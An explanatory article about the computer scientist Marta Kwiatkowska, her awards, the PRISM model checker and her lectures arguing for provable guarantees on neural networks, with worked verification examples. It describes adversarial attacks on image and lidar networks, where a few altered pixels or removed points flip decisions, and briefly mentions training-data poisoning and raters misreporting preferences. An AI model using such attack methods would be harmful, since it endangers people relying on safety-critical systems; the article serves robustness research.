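# Marta Kwiatkowska's honours and her public case for verifiable AI

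## The honours and the work they reward

Marta Kwiatkowska is a Polish-British computer scientist who has been Professor of Computing Systems at the University of Oxford since 2007. Her field is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check what a computer system can and cannot do. She led the development of PRISM, a widely used program for checking systems that behave partly by chance. She was born in 1957, according to the Royal Society's *Portrait of Marta Kwiatkowska* (2019), studied at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and took her doctorate at Leicester. She then taught at Leicester and, from 1994, at Birmingham, where she became a professor in 2001, according to Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska*. In 2018 and 2019 she received three major honours: the Royal Society Milner Award, election as a Fellow of the Royal Society, and the Lovelace Medal of BCS, the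 British professional body for computing. She has argued in public lectures that AI systems making high-stakes decisions need mathematical guarantees as well as good test scores.

Testing a system on some inputs can reveal faults, but it shows nothing certain about the inputs nobody tried. Formal verification tries to close that gap. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An algorithm then either proves that the model satisfies the specification or finds a counterexample. "The airbag should open quickly" is too vague to be a specification. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, gave a version an algorithm can use: after the trigger, the airbag deploys within 20 milliseconds with probability at least 0.999.

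Her more recent work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives good answers on example data. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so an engineer cannot find a mistake by reading them. A network with excellent test scores may recognise a photograph of a stop sign, then give a wrong answer after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Proving that none exists near a given input is also formal verification, but it needs different methods from those she became known for.

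### Probabilistic model checking

Many systems involve chance. Radio messages get lost and components wear out. Some protocols also use randomness on purpose. For example, two devices whose transmissions keep colliding can each wait a random time before trying again. Engineers want to know how likely such systems are to fail, since knowing only that a failure is possible is often not much use. Probabilistic model checking computes that likelihood.

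Suppose a hypothetical device has one job. At each step it finishes with probability 0.5, fails permanently with probability 0.1, or tries again with probability 0.4. A model of the device has three states (trying, finished, failed) and fixed probabilities of moving between them. This kind of model is a discrete-time Markov chain.

Let x be the probability that the device ever finishes. It can finish on the first step, with probability 0.5. Or it can end up trying again, with probability 0.4, and then its chance of finishing is x once more, because earlier attempts have no effect on later ones. So:

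x = 0.5 + 0.4x

This gives 0.6x = 0.5, and x = 5/6, or about 0.833. The remaining 1/6 is the probability of failing for good.

With a deadline, the chance of finishing depends on how many steps are allowed. It is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 within two steps, 0.78 within three, and 0.812 within four.

Suppose the specification is "finish with probability at least 0.8". In temporal logic, a notation for describing events over time, an engineer would write this as P≥0.8 [ F finished ], where F means "at some point in the future". The checker computes a probability of 0.833, so the specification holds. If the engineer adds a deadline of two steps, the probability falls to 0.7 and the specification fails. It also fails with a deadline of three steps, but holds with four. So two people who both want the device to "finish with probability at least 0.8" can get opposite verdicts if only one of them has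 a deadline in mind.

The answer of 5/6 is exact for the model, whereas a thousand simulated runs would give only an estimate. But if the real device fails with probability 0.15 and retries with probability 0.35, its chance of ever finishing drops to 0.5/0.65, about 0.77, and it misses the target. The original proof would still be correct for the model, but it would not apply to the real device.

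A model that includes choices as well as probabilities is called a Markov decision process. Suppose the device also has a careful mode, in which each step finishes with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.05 and retries with probability 0.65. If the device always uses careful mode, it eventually finishes with probability 0.3/0.35, or about 0.857, which is higher than in the ordinary mode. With a two-step deadline, though, that probability falls to 0.495. A checker can compute the best and worst results over every possible way of choosing, and can output the choices that achieve the best result. Engineers can use those choices to make a controller that is "correct by construction", meaning that the way it is built from the specification ensures that it meets the specification, with no separate check afterwards. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*,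 describe a clear shift towards this use in recent years, above all in robotics.

### PRISM and its uses

A model with three states gives one equation, which anyone can solve by hand, but a Bluetooth protocol study that Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite needed models with more than ten billion states each. With PRISM, the user describes the system in a simple modelling language and states the properties in temporal logic. PRISM then constructs the model and, according to its manual, automatically analyses the properties against it.

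Development of PRISM began at Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release came in 2001, according to a talk by its three main developers, *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024). Gethin Norman is now at Glasgow and David Parker is now at Oxford. The tool is still in active development, with version 4.10 announced on its news page in January 2026.

Researchers and engineers have applied probabilistic model checking, with PRISM and similar tools, to a wide range of problems. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe engineers who checked two airbag designs against safety standards and traced the precise causes of the violations. Other researchers combined models of the heart and of pacemakers to compute how likely the device was to work correctly. A study of a fault-tolerant circuit design found a flaw in an earlier analysis of it. In biology, researchers modelled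 a cell-signalling pathway, and laboratory experiments later confirmed the results. Robots in offices and care homes have used the method in their control software to replan as their maps changed. Researchers have also applied it to football tactics and exchanges in the US Supreme Court.

A model checker can settle a question about the model it is given, but a theorem about networks of every size needs a further argument. In one case from the survey, Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured in 2005 which starting positions make a certain self-repairing network slowest to recover. The conjecture held up when they tested it with probabilistic model checking, but a general proof took other mathematicians more than ten years.

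By June 2026 PRISM's bibliography listed 973 publications related to the tool. PRISM's separate list of work from outside the team had 715 entries in January 2026, so roughly three quarters of this literature comes from other people. The most recent download figure, more than 80,000, is older and comes from CWI's *Marta Kwiatkowska and Susan Murphy win Van Wijngaarden Awards 2021*. PRISM (2024) named three companies that had used the tool: Fujitsu for cloud computing, Honeywell for designs that tolerate faults, and TRW Automotive for the safety of airbags. All this is strong evidence of use in research but weaker evidence about products, since downloads and papers do not show how many finished devices owe their safety to a PRISM analysis.

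### The three main honours

The Milner Award and the Lovelace Medal both reward probabilistic verification, and neither citation mentions neural networks. The Royal Society announced her election as a fellow without giving an individual reason, so it is unclear which work the fellowship rewards.

The Royal Society gives the Milner Award each year, with support from Microsoft Research, for outstanding achievement in computer science by a European researcher. It is named after the computing pioneer Robin Milner (1934–2010). Kwiatkowska won it in 2018 for contributing to "the theoretical and practical development of stochastic and quantitative model checking", according to *When to trust a self-driving car*, the Royal Society's page for her prize lecture. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and "quantitative" means that the checker returns numbers, such as a probability or an expected cost,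 as well as a yes or no. The award came with a medal and a gift of £5,000, and she was the first woman to win it, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska announced as Milner Award Medallist*. Her prize lecture that November covered systems that learn, but winners choose their own lecture topics, so the Society's citation is the better guide to what the award recognised.

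The award is separate from the Milner Lecture, which she gave six years earlier. *Marta Kwiatkowska*, her official University of Oxford biography, describes the lecture as an honour for theoretical work with significance for practical computing. She delivered it at the University of Edinburgh on 25 September 2012, on verification for "ubiquitous computing", the small computers built into everyday surroundings.

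Her election to the Royal Society followed on 16 April 2019. The Royal Society (2019) announced fifty-one new Fellows together, "for their exceptional contributions to science", and listed each one's name and post. Kwiatkowska's entry gives her Oxford chair and Trinity fellowship but does not mention her research. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska one of five Oxford academics who have been elected* repeats this description of the group, but also explains how Fellows are chosen. Existing Fellows propose candidates, about 700 are under consideration in a given year, and peer review reduces them to at most 52 new Fellows.

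The Royal Society's current profile, *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*, attaches the model-checking citation only to her Milner Award, though Wikipedia gives it as the reason for her fellowship. The profile credits her with fundamental contributions to model checking for probabilistic systems and describes her current focus as the safety and robustness of automated decision-making in AI. That focus is not evidence of why she was elected in 2019, because the text mentions a 2024 prize and so was written or revised at least five years after the vote. Probabilistic verification is the most likely reason, but this is an inference from how much of her reputation in 2019 rested on PRISM.

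BCS awarded her the Lovelace Medal later in 2019. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska named as BCS Lovelace Medal Winner 2019* describes the medal as the top award in computing in the UK and says she won it for her "major contributions to probabilistic and quantitative verification". BCS's list of past winners gives a different reason, "for probabilistic model checking for the data-rich world". That phrase is the title of the lecture she was due to give as medallist on 24 March 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska to deliver Lovelace lecture*. BCS seems to have entered it in the list by mistake, in place of the citation. BCS's page for the lecture gives the same reason as the Oxford announcement, her research in probabilistic and quantitative verification.

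The Lovelace announcement does mention AI, in a list of things people had modelled with PRISM: communications protocols, cell biology and, "more recently, adaptive and artificial intelligence systems". That is still praise for PRISM's range. The clearest backing for her work on neural networks in those years was a research grant, which funded future work, whereas the two prizes rewarded work already done. In March 2019, a month before the Royal Society election, PRISM's news page reported that she had won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for a project on automated reasoning about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

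### Later recognition and service on award panels

Most of the later honours reward the same kind of work, but the accompanying biographies now also mention AI. CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, gave her one of its two Van Wijngaarden Awards for 2021, for research on "preventing software faults". The pandemic delayed the ceremony until 3 November 2022. CWI's profile of her listed "safety for AI" as the latest area in which she had applied PRISM. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her an International Honorary Member in 2023. Its biography, *Marta Zofia Kwiatkowska*, focuses mostly on probabilistic verification and adds that she is now working on safety and robustness for machine learning.

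In 2024 PRISM won the Test-of-Time Tool Award of ETAPS, the main European conference on software science. Kwiatkowska shared it with Norman and Parker, as she had shared a 2016 award for PRISM from the Haifa Verification Conference. In ETAPS's *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award*, the committee calls PRISM "THE software tool that demonstrated that probabilistic model checking is feasible". In the University of Oxford's *Academic team behind preeminent software tool recognised with ETAPS award*, Kwiatkowska described the tool as the result of many years of teamwork.

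Most recently, the Polish Academy of Sciences elected her a foreign member in its technical sciences section in June 2026, according to Academia Europaea (2026). The Centre for Theoretical Physics' *Prof. Tilman Pfau Elected Foreign Member of the Polish Academy of Sciences* (2026) reports that the Academy chose 66 foreign members from 86 candidates that year.

Since winning the Milner Award in 2018 and the Lovelace Medal in 2019, Kwiatkowska has helped to choose later winners of both. According to the Royal Society, she chaired the Milner Award Committee from January 2021 to December 2024. The committee assesses nominations and advises the Society's Council, which she joined in November 2024. BCS lists her on the 2024 selection panel for the research side of the Lovelace Medal.

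## The argument of her public lectures, 2017 to 2026

Kwiatkowska's lectures moved from robots to cars and then to AI in general, but her argument has changed much less. She argues that neural networks are fragile and that people tend to rely on machines more than they should, so where a wrong decision could hurt someone, somebody should be able to prove something about that decision.

### From robots to AI in general

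Kwiatkowska lectured on safety and trust for mobile robots in 2016, but neural networks first appeared in her titles in 2017. She still spoke about robots at that year's Hay Festival. In *When to Trust a Robot…* (Kwiatkowska, 2017), she asked a general audience how people can know when to trust a driverless car or a robot helper at home, and how much the robots should trust us. In July she gave a keynote, "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks", at the verification conference CAV in Heidelberg, according to the University of Oxford's list of her talks. That winter she wrote in her department's magazine, in *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, that the safety of AI systems was "the most pertinent challenge facing us today".

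Her Royal Society Milner Award lecture of November 2018 had a self-driving car in the title but covered much of her older work. She repeated it in London a year later, with more slides on pacemakers, heart-signal wristbands and DNA computing than on neural networks. She used the pacemaker as her example of a guarantee. An engineer can write the basic requirement in one line (keep the heart between 60 and 100 beats per minute), combine a model of the device with a model of the heart, and check that the requirement holds. Nobody can write a comparable line for "recognise a red light in a photograph". She came to this problem at the end of the lecture. According to the Royal Society's summary, the lecture was about how to ensure that learning systems behave correctly in situations they did not meet in training.

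Kwiatkowska dropped the car from her title in October 2019, when she gave a fifteen-minute keynote at an industry conference in London. In that talk, *When to trust AI* (Kwiatkowska, 2019), she told the audience that the instability of neural networks "raises concerns about the readiness of this technology for widespread deployment". She used the same words in the abstract of a May 2025 talk in Amsterdam, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, though companies had deployed a great deal of machine learning in between.

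Kwiatkowska gave her Lovelace lecture online in May 2021, more than a year later than planned. She returned to her earlier field, probabilistic model checking, and discussed AI as one source of the uncertainty that probabilistic models have to describe, according to BCS's summary. In February 2022 she spoke online to AI researchers at the AAAI conference. There, in *Safety and Robustness for Deep Learning with Provable Guarantees*, Kwiatkowska (2022) argued that software engineers need rigorous development methods that also cover the parts of a program that learn from data.

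She gave the fullest version of the argument in September 2023, in a lecture in Warsaw and a companion paper published with her Oxford colleague Xiyue Zhang. She gave a seminar with the paper's title in Singapore the following May, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Seminar by Prof Marta Kwiatkowska (University of Oxford), 3pm Thu 30 May* (2024).

Since then her lectures have covered a wider range of systems and threats. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025), delivered in Amsterdam, dealt with policies, the rules a robot or program follows to choose one action after another. A policy can go wrong over a sequence of decisions, so a guarantee about a single image does not cover it. In October 2025 she was one of four keynote speakers at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bologna (AIhub, *Looking ahead to #ECAI2025*, 2025).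 In her abstract for that talk, "Provably Robust Artificial Intelligence?", published in ECAI's *Keynote Speakers*, she added two dangers: poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and strategic behaviour. She had given an example of strategic behaviour in Amsterdam. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers, and a rater who misreports a preference can pull the system in a direction that suits the rater. A winter school in Maia, Portugal, announced a more technical course by Kwiatkowska, *Probabilistic Verification for Neural Networks*, for January 2026.

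### The traffic-light study

One experiment turns up in her slides again and again. Nexar, a dashboard-camera company, had published more than 18,000 images from the road, each with the label red, green or no traffic light, and challenged researchers to train networks to tell them apart. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the winning network, among others. They wrote a program that searches for small changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer. It needs no knowledge of how the network works inside. (Her slides date the study to 2018, when the conference version came out.)

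The program cut the winning network's accuracy from 95% to 0%. On average it changed three pixels per image and took 0.304 seconds, according to the slides of Kwiatkowska's Warsaw lecture, *When to trust AI…* (2023). In the three pictures she usually shows, changing one pixel made the network label a red light green, with a confidence of 68%, 95% and 78%. The 95% confidence is the most worrying, because a safety system that stepped in only when the network was unsure would probably have missed that mistake.

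In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) concede that the one-pixel case is "arguably an artificial example", and describe it as potentially unsafe if the car has no fallback. Wicker and colleagues had made a similar concession about another traffic light in their paper, because a real controller would also use other sensors. To cause the error in a moving car, someone would have to keep altering the images between the camera and the network. The experiment tested a network on stored images, and did not measure how often a car would run a red light or how often the wrong pixels change by accident. It does show that a network can score 95% on ordinary images and zero on nearly identical ones.

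Kwiatkowska has some replies to the charge that adversarial examples are artificial. In her 2017 article, she described a photograph of an Oxford traffic light that a different network took for an oven after the program had changed eleven pixels. The network still got it wrong when the researchers printed the altered picture and photographed it from several angles and distances, so the failure did not depend on a perfect digital file. In her Cambridge lecture, *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees*, Kwiatkowska (2019) warned her audience not to "overfocus on digital attacks" and to think about physical ones. Her usual example is a speed-limit sign on which somebody has modified the digit 3. She follows it with a real and very confusing road sign from Alaska, which involves no attacker.

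Other sensors may not be a safe fallback either, if a neural network also interprets their data. The Cambridge slides include a study of networks that recognise objects from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A network that had correctly identified a car misidentified it after the researchers removed 56 carefully chosen points from the scan. When they removed points at random, it took 1,385 to cause an error. This helps her case, since lidar is the kind of extra sensor meant to catch a camera's mistakes. But it also suggests that accidental failures are much rarer than deliberate ones, because random removal took about 25 times as many points.

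### From fragile networks to provable guarantees

An unstable network does limited harm if someone checks its answers, but Kwiatkowska argues that people often won't. She and Zhang think "the natural propensity of humans to overtrust automation" makes a hurried roll-out of AI more dangerous. They state this as a fact and cite no study beside it. The claim is plausible, but it depends more on psychology than the other steps in her argument do, and her own experiments cannot test it.

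She then limits the argument to high-stakes decisions, where an avoidable mistake causes harm or a large cost. The limit is partly practical, because proofs about neural networks take a lot of computing. Kwiatkowska and Zhang therefore recommend proofs for settings where safety or security is critical, and suggest diagnostic methods that need less computing for less critical situations.

In Cambridge, under a heading about unwelcome news of self-driving cars, Kwiatkowska asked, "How can this happen if we have 99.9% accuracy?" Part of her answer is that networks fail differently from ordinary programs. When an ordinary program fails on an unusual case, the cause is often a condition the programmer forgot, which another programmer can find by reading the code. A network's unusual cases are examples missing from its training data, and there is no list of them to test.

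There are also far too many possible inputs. One of her slides shows a picture of a tree, 4,000 pixels by 2,000, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 24 million numbers. If each colour value has 256 possible levels, then:

- one pixel can change in 8 million × 16.8 million ways, or about 134 trillion
- three pixels can change in about 4 × 10⁴¹ ways

A tester trying a million images a second would need more than four years to check every one-pixel change to this photograph, and could never finish the three-pixel changes. Any test is therefore a sample, which can give a fair estimate of how often the network fails on similar images. Kwiatkowska called testing "insufficient" in Warsaw because a sample leaves images unchecked, while a proof can cover every image in a defined set without trying them one at a time.

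This is a good argument that testing cannot rule out every failure, but a weaker argument that anyone needs to rule them all out. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, which are also samples, and accept that some patients will have bad reactions. Someone could reasonably treat a driverless car the same way, and ask only that it crash less often than people do.

Kwiatkowska accepts part of this. In the 2019 repeat of her Royal Society lecture she called it "too strict" to require that no adversarial examples exist, and she made the same point in Amsterdam six years later. She also wants guarantees about probabilities, such as her 2019 example of a car with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing within the hour. That target would be far too lax, since a car driven for an hour a day could crash about once every three years. But the example shows that a guarantee, in her sense,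 can allow for failure. The engineer derives the probability from a mathematical model and can say what it depends on, whereas a tester estimates it from the journeys the car happened to make.

Her case is strongest where someone is trying to cause the failure. Average performance on ordinary images is a fair guide to ordinary driving, but a poor one when an attacker can search for the worst image and use it, as the program in the traffic-light study did. For accidental failures, it is much less clear whether proof is better than a very large amount of testing.

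In Amsterdam in 2025, Kwiatkowska also complained that AI researchers concentrate on performance and that the use of certification was lagging behind as models became more complex. She uses "certification" to mean establishing a provable guarantee for a trained network's decisions.

### Trust, regulation and accountability

In Warsaw, Kwiatkowska defined "trust", a word that appears in many of her titles, as the "willingness to depend on and be vulnerable to the actions of another party". She regards it as subjective, quickly lost and hard to rebuild. Trust also affects how much people rely on a machine, and in her lectures on self-driving cars she warned about both too much and too little of it. A driver might stop watching the road because the car has behaved well so far (overtrust), or switch off a braking system that works (undertrust). Kwiatkowska wants trust to follow from sound engineering,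 by which she means rigour, standards, compliance and a proper process of safety assurance, with proof as one part of it.

She then asked whom or what people are supposed to trust, and who is responsible. Passengers cannot inspect a neural network or hold it responsible for an accident, so she argued that if something goes wrong, there must be evidence of what happened and a way to establish accountability. She had already raised the worry that nobody can hold a black box to account in the 2018 lecture. By 2023 she was applying the point beyond cars, for example to a system that predicts whether a borrower will default, where the borrower may reasonably want to know the reasons for a decision.

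Kwiatkowska compared regulation to the "red flag" laws of the nineteenth century, the best known of which required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. People now mostly remember these laws as a joke about timid regulators. She used them to argue that new technologies usually have a bumpy start, and that both the vehicles and the rules must be fit for purpose before people can trust them, especially in crowded cities. She was therefore calling for better rules as well as more of them. In the Warsaw slides, she does not propose a particular law, a maximum failure rate or a regulator to enforce it.

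She returned to the subject in a video interview with the Polish science broadcaster Maciej Kawecki, apparently recorded after PRISM's 2024 award. The available account is a machine-made summary by TubeGraph, so its details are less reliable than her slides. According to it, she compared robotaxis to early aeroplanes, which governments began to regulate after accidents in the 1920s, and said that the rules for training, testing and verifying AI were still inadequate. She did not favour a collective worldwide halt to AI development in particular areas, since regulations differ between countries. She also pointed out that a robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure can block an ambulance. This is a useful warning for specification writers, because a car could perfectly obey a rule that sounds safe, such as "stop if in doubt", and still block the ambulance.

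### Debates, workshops and advisory posts

Kwiatkowska has also brought others together to debate these questions. The University of Oxford lists her as an organiser of several workshops on social trust in autonomous robots, including two in 2016 and 2017 whose titles also mentioned morality. In July 2018 she helped to organise the Federated Logic Conference in Oxford, which included a summit called "Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods". On 16 July the Oxford Union, the student debating society, hosted a public debate on the ethics and morality of robotics. The University credits her with organising the debate but does not say that she took a side.

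She has held two advisory posts close to public policy. In 2019 she joined the Royal Society's working group on digital technology and the planet, and in 2020 she joined the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. The second is more relevant to her lectures because the first was about computing and the environment. The posts show that people working on policy wanted her expertise, but not that she changed any policy. The University's list includes no recommendation from either group that is credited to her.

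## What a provable guarantee for a neural network says

When Kwiatkowska asks for a provable guarantee about a neural network, she is asking for a theorem about one particular trained network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang build the theorem from two conditions: a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. If f is the network, the theorem reads:

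for every input x, if x meets the precondition, then f(x) meets the postcondition

A verifier, the program that tries to settle such a statement, can also stop without finding either a proof or a counterexample.

For some networks the conditions are easy to write. If a network balances a pole on a moving cart, an engineer might require it to push the cart left whenever the pole is leaning and falling left. Image recognition has no such simple requirement, so *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) uses a narrower one. The user takes one image and judges how large a region of similar images to mark out around it, keeping the region small enough that a person would see the same thing in all of them. The network's decision on that image is safe if the network gives every image in the region the same class. Once the region is chosen, checking this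 is a mathematical problem.

### Local robustness and the maximum safe radius

The usual name for this property is local robustness. For an image x and a distance ε, it requires that:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, f gives x′ the same class as x

The guarantee is local because it concerns a single input, x, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not apply to another.

The meaning of ε depends on how the user measures distance. One common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. Another, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L∞ limit of 2/255, each colour value can change by at most two of its 256 levels, which a person would hardly notice.

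A network can also be robust and still wrong if it gives every image in the region the same incorrect class. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition rules this out by requiring the class to match the correct label of the original image.

The maximum safe radius is the largest ε for which the decision stays the same. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, but it is possible to find upper and lower bounds. If a search finds a misclassified image at distance 3 and a verifier proves that none exists within distance 1, the radius is at least 1 and less than 3. A search can only lower the upper bound. The lower bound has to come from a proof, because a search that finds nothing may have missed a misclassified image.

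Kwiatkowska and Zhang give figures for a photograph of a German "keep right" sign. The decision is certified safe up to an L2 distance of 1.463, and the best upper bound on the safe distance is about 3, so the bounds don't establish whether an image at distance 2 could change the decision. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white moves the image a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the proven distance.

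Both figures come from a method that treats the problem as a game. One player picks a feature of the image, the other changes it, and together they look for the nearest image that the network gets wrong. The method checks only points on a grid, so it needs a limit on how fast the network's output can change between them. If that limit is set too low, the lower bound may be false.

### A network small enough to check by hand

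Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the proofs with a tiny network. Its only non-linear ingredient is ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2z3 − z4

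The larger output decides the class. The task is to prove that y1 ≥ y2 for every input in the square.

Testing can't do this, since the square contains infinitely many points. Bound propagation can. It works out limits on the first layer, uses them to get limits on the next, and carries on to the outputs. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2. Over that range, ReLU(s) is never below 0 and never above the straight line 1 + s/2. So:

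z1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2

z2 ≤ 1 + (x1 − x2)/2

z1 + 3z2 ≤ 4 + 2x1 − x2 ≤ 7

This puts y1 between 0 and 7. Neither z3 nor z4 can be negative, so y2 is at most 0. Therefore y1 ≥ 0 ≥ y2 everywhere in the square, which completes the proof without running the network on any input.

The exact wording of the requirement matters even here. Both outputs are 0 at x1 = −1, x2 = 0, as they are over a quarter of the square, so the stricter requirement y1 > y2 would be false.

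Suppose the requirement is y1 ≤ 6.5. It is true, because the largest value of y1 is 6, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. But the calculation above only gives y1 ≤ 7, which neither proves the requirement nor refutes it. The bound is loose because x1 + x2 is 0 at that corner, so z1 is 0, but the straight line allows z1 to be as high as 1.

The remedy is to split the problem at the point where ReLU bends:

- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then z1 is exactly x1 + x2, and y1 ≤ 3 + 2.5x1 − 0.5x2 ≤ 6.
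- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then z1 is exactly 0, and y1 ≤ 3 + 1.5(x1 − x2) ≤ 6.

Every input falls under at least one of these cases, so y1 never exceeds 6 and the requirement holds.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property. Bound propagation is sound because its straight lines never leave out a value that the network can produce. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a correct verdict, and bound propagation is not complete because it could not prove or disprove y1 ≤ 6.5. Splitting makes it complete, because once every ReLU is fixed to one side of its bend, the network is linear in each case and standard methods can settle the question exactly. If the requirement were y1 ≤ 5.5, a complete verifier would return a counterexample such as x1 = 1, x2 = −1, while bound propagation alone would still give no answer.

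Completeness can require a great deal of computation. Three of the ReLUs in this network could fall on either side of the bend (the input to z3 is never negative), which makes up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. With fifty such ReLUs there could be about 10¹⁵. One network tested on small images in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) has 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer alone. Many of them stay on one side for a given region, and a good verifier splits only where it helps (one split was enough above), but in the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially.

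### The share of inputs that are safe

In Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska presented several weaker guarantees that allow some failures. One is a proof that at least a given share of the inputs in a region are safe. An ordinary verifier rejects the whole region if it finds one bad input, but this kind of proof can still show how much of the region is safe.

As an example, suppose the same small network must satisfy y1 ≤ 5. This holds for 98.3% of the square but fails near the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1. Bound propagation gave y1 ≤ 4 + 2x1 − x2, so the output is certain to be acceptable wherever 4 + 2x1 − x2 ≤ 5, which covers 75% of the square. Splitting at x1 + x2 = 0, as before, raises the proven share to 88.9%. Further splits would bring it closer to 98.3% but never past it, so the user can stop at any point and still have a valid answer.

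The set of inputs that lead to an acceptable output is called the preimage, and this technique is preimage approximation. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the technique into a tool that approximates the preimage with many flat-sided pieces. They tested it on a network with six layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They allowed every pixel to change by up to a set amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, and required the tool to cover at least 75% of the resulting images that the network still classifies correctly.

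| Largest change per pixel | Pieces needed | Share of the safe set covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 seconds |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 seconds |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 seconds |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had won the field's annual competition. With changes of up to 0.026, both tools covered the whole region in about three seconds. With changes of up to 0.04, PREMAP covered 100% of the region in three seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN had no answer after 267. PREMAP's advantage is smaller than it looks, because α,β-CROWN was trying to prove that the whole region was safe, while PREMAP's coverage was estimated from random samples. Every piece PREMAP returns is provably safe, but a figure of 100% could still miss a tiny gap containing an adversarial example.

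The newest version, PREMAP2, can handle networks closer to those that real vision systems use. Björklund and colleagues tested it on 32-by-32-pixel images of German traffic signs. They placed a rectangular patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels on each sign and let it take any colours, as a stand-in for graffiti or a sunbeam. The goal was to cover 90% of the safe patterns within ten minutes on one graphics card. For a convolutional network, the standard design for images, PREMAP2 managed this in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for the original PREMAP. PREMAP2 took 204 seconds on average, including timeouts. For a simpler, fully connected network, PREMAP2 succeeded in 85% of cases and PREMAP in 50%. These percentages are the tools' success rates, not the share of signs that were safe.

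A proven share is most useful when the changes are accidental. It counts every pattern in the region equally, although dirt and sunlight produce some patterns far more often than others. PREMAP2 lets the user give more weight to the more likely ones. The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker, who can pick even a very rare bad pattern. Björklund and colleagues note that safe sets tend to fill nearly the whole region, since most random changes do not fool a network. A share of 99% may therefore be common even among networks that an attacker can fool easily.

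### Networks with uncertain weights

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the traffic-light study showed. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It behaves like a large collection of networks, some more probable than others, and averages their outputs. If those outputs conflict, the average has low confidence, and the system can answer "don't know".

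The guarantee can then be a probability. In Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska defined safety as a limit on the probability that the region contains an adversarial example, given the data the network learned from. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) shows how to bound that probability. The method takes a small range of weights and uses bound propagation to calculate limits on the outputs for all those weights and all inputs in the region. If every output within those limits is acceptable, all the networks in that range are safe. Suppose ranges with a total probability of 0.7 are found safe, and others with a total of 0.1 are found unsafe. A network drawn at random is then safe with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, because the remaining 0.2 is undecided.

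They also bound the averaged output, which is what the system acts on. One of their examples is a network with 471,000 weights that distinguishes German speed limit signs from warning signs. For a photograph of a 50 km/h sign, they proved that the probability of "speed limit" stays at 0.81 or more when every colour value can change by up to 2/255. With two classes, any probability above 0.5 settles the decision, so no adversarial example exists in that region. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class's probability reaches 0.75 anywhere in the region. This guarantee is valuable for a car's vision system because it means small changes to the picture cannot make the network confident about a sign that does not exist.

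Wicker and colleagues got the result for the larger network only after training it specially to resist attacks. Telling two classes of traffic sign apart is also much easier than distinguishing all 43 in the full collection. Their quick results are for far smaller aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with about 5,000 weights, whose key properties they could check in under a second. The bounds are certain, but they take the distribution over the weights as given. Kwiatkowska and Zhang warn that standard ways of computing that distribution tend to underestimate uncertainty. If so, a proven probability of 0.81 may be too high for the real world, even if the proof is correct.

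### The worst few per cent of cases

An average can hide a group of very bad outcomes, so Kwiatkowska proposes bounding the network's average performance over its worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. In Amsterdam she suggested using the worst 5%.

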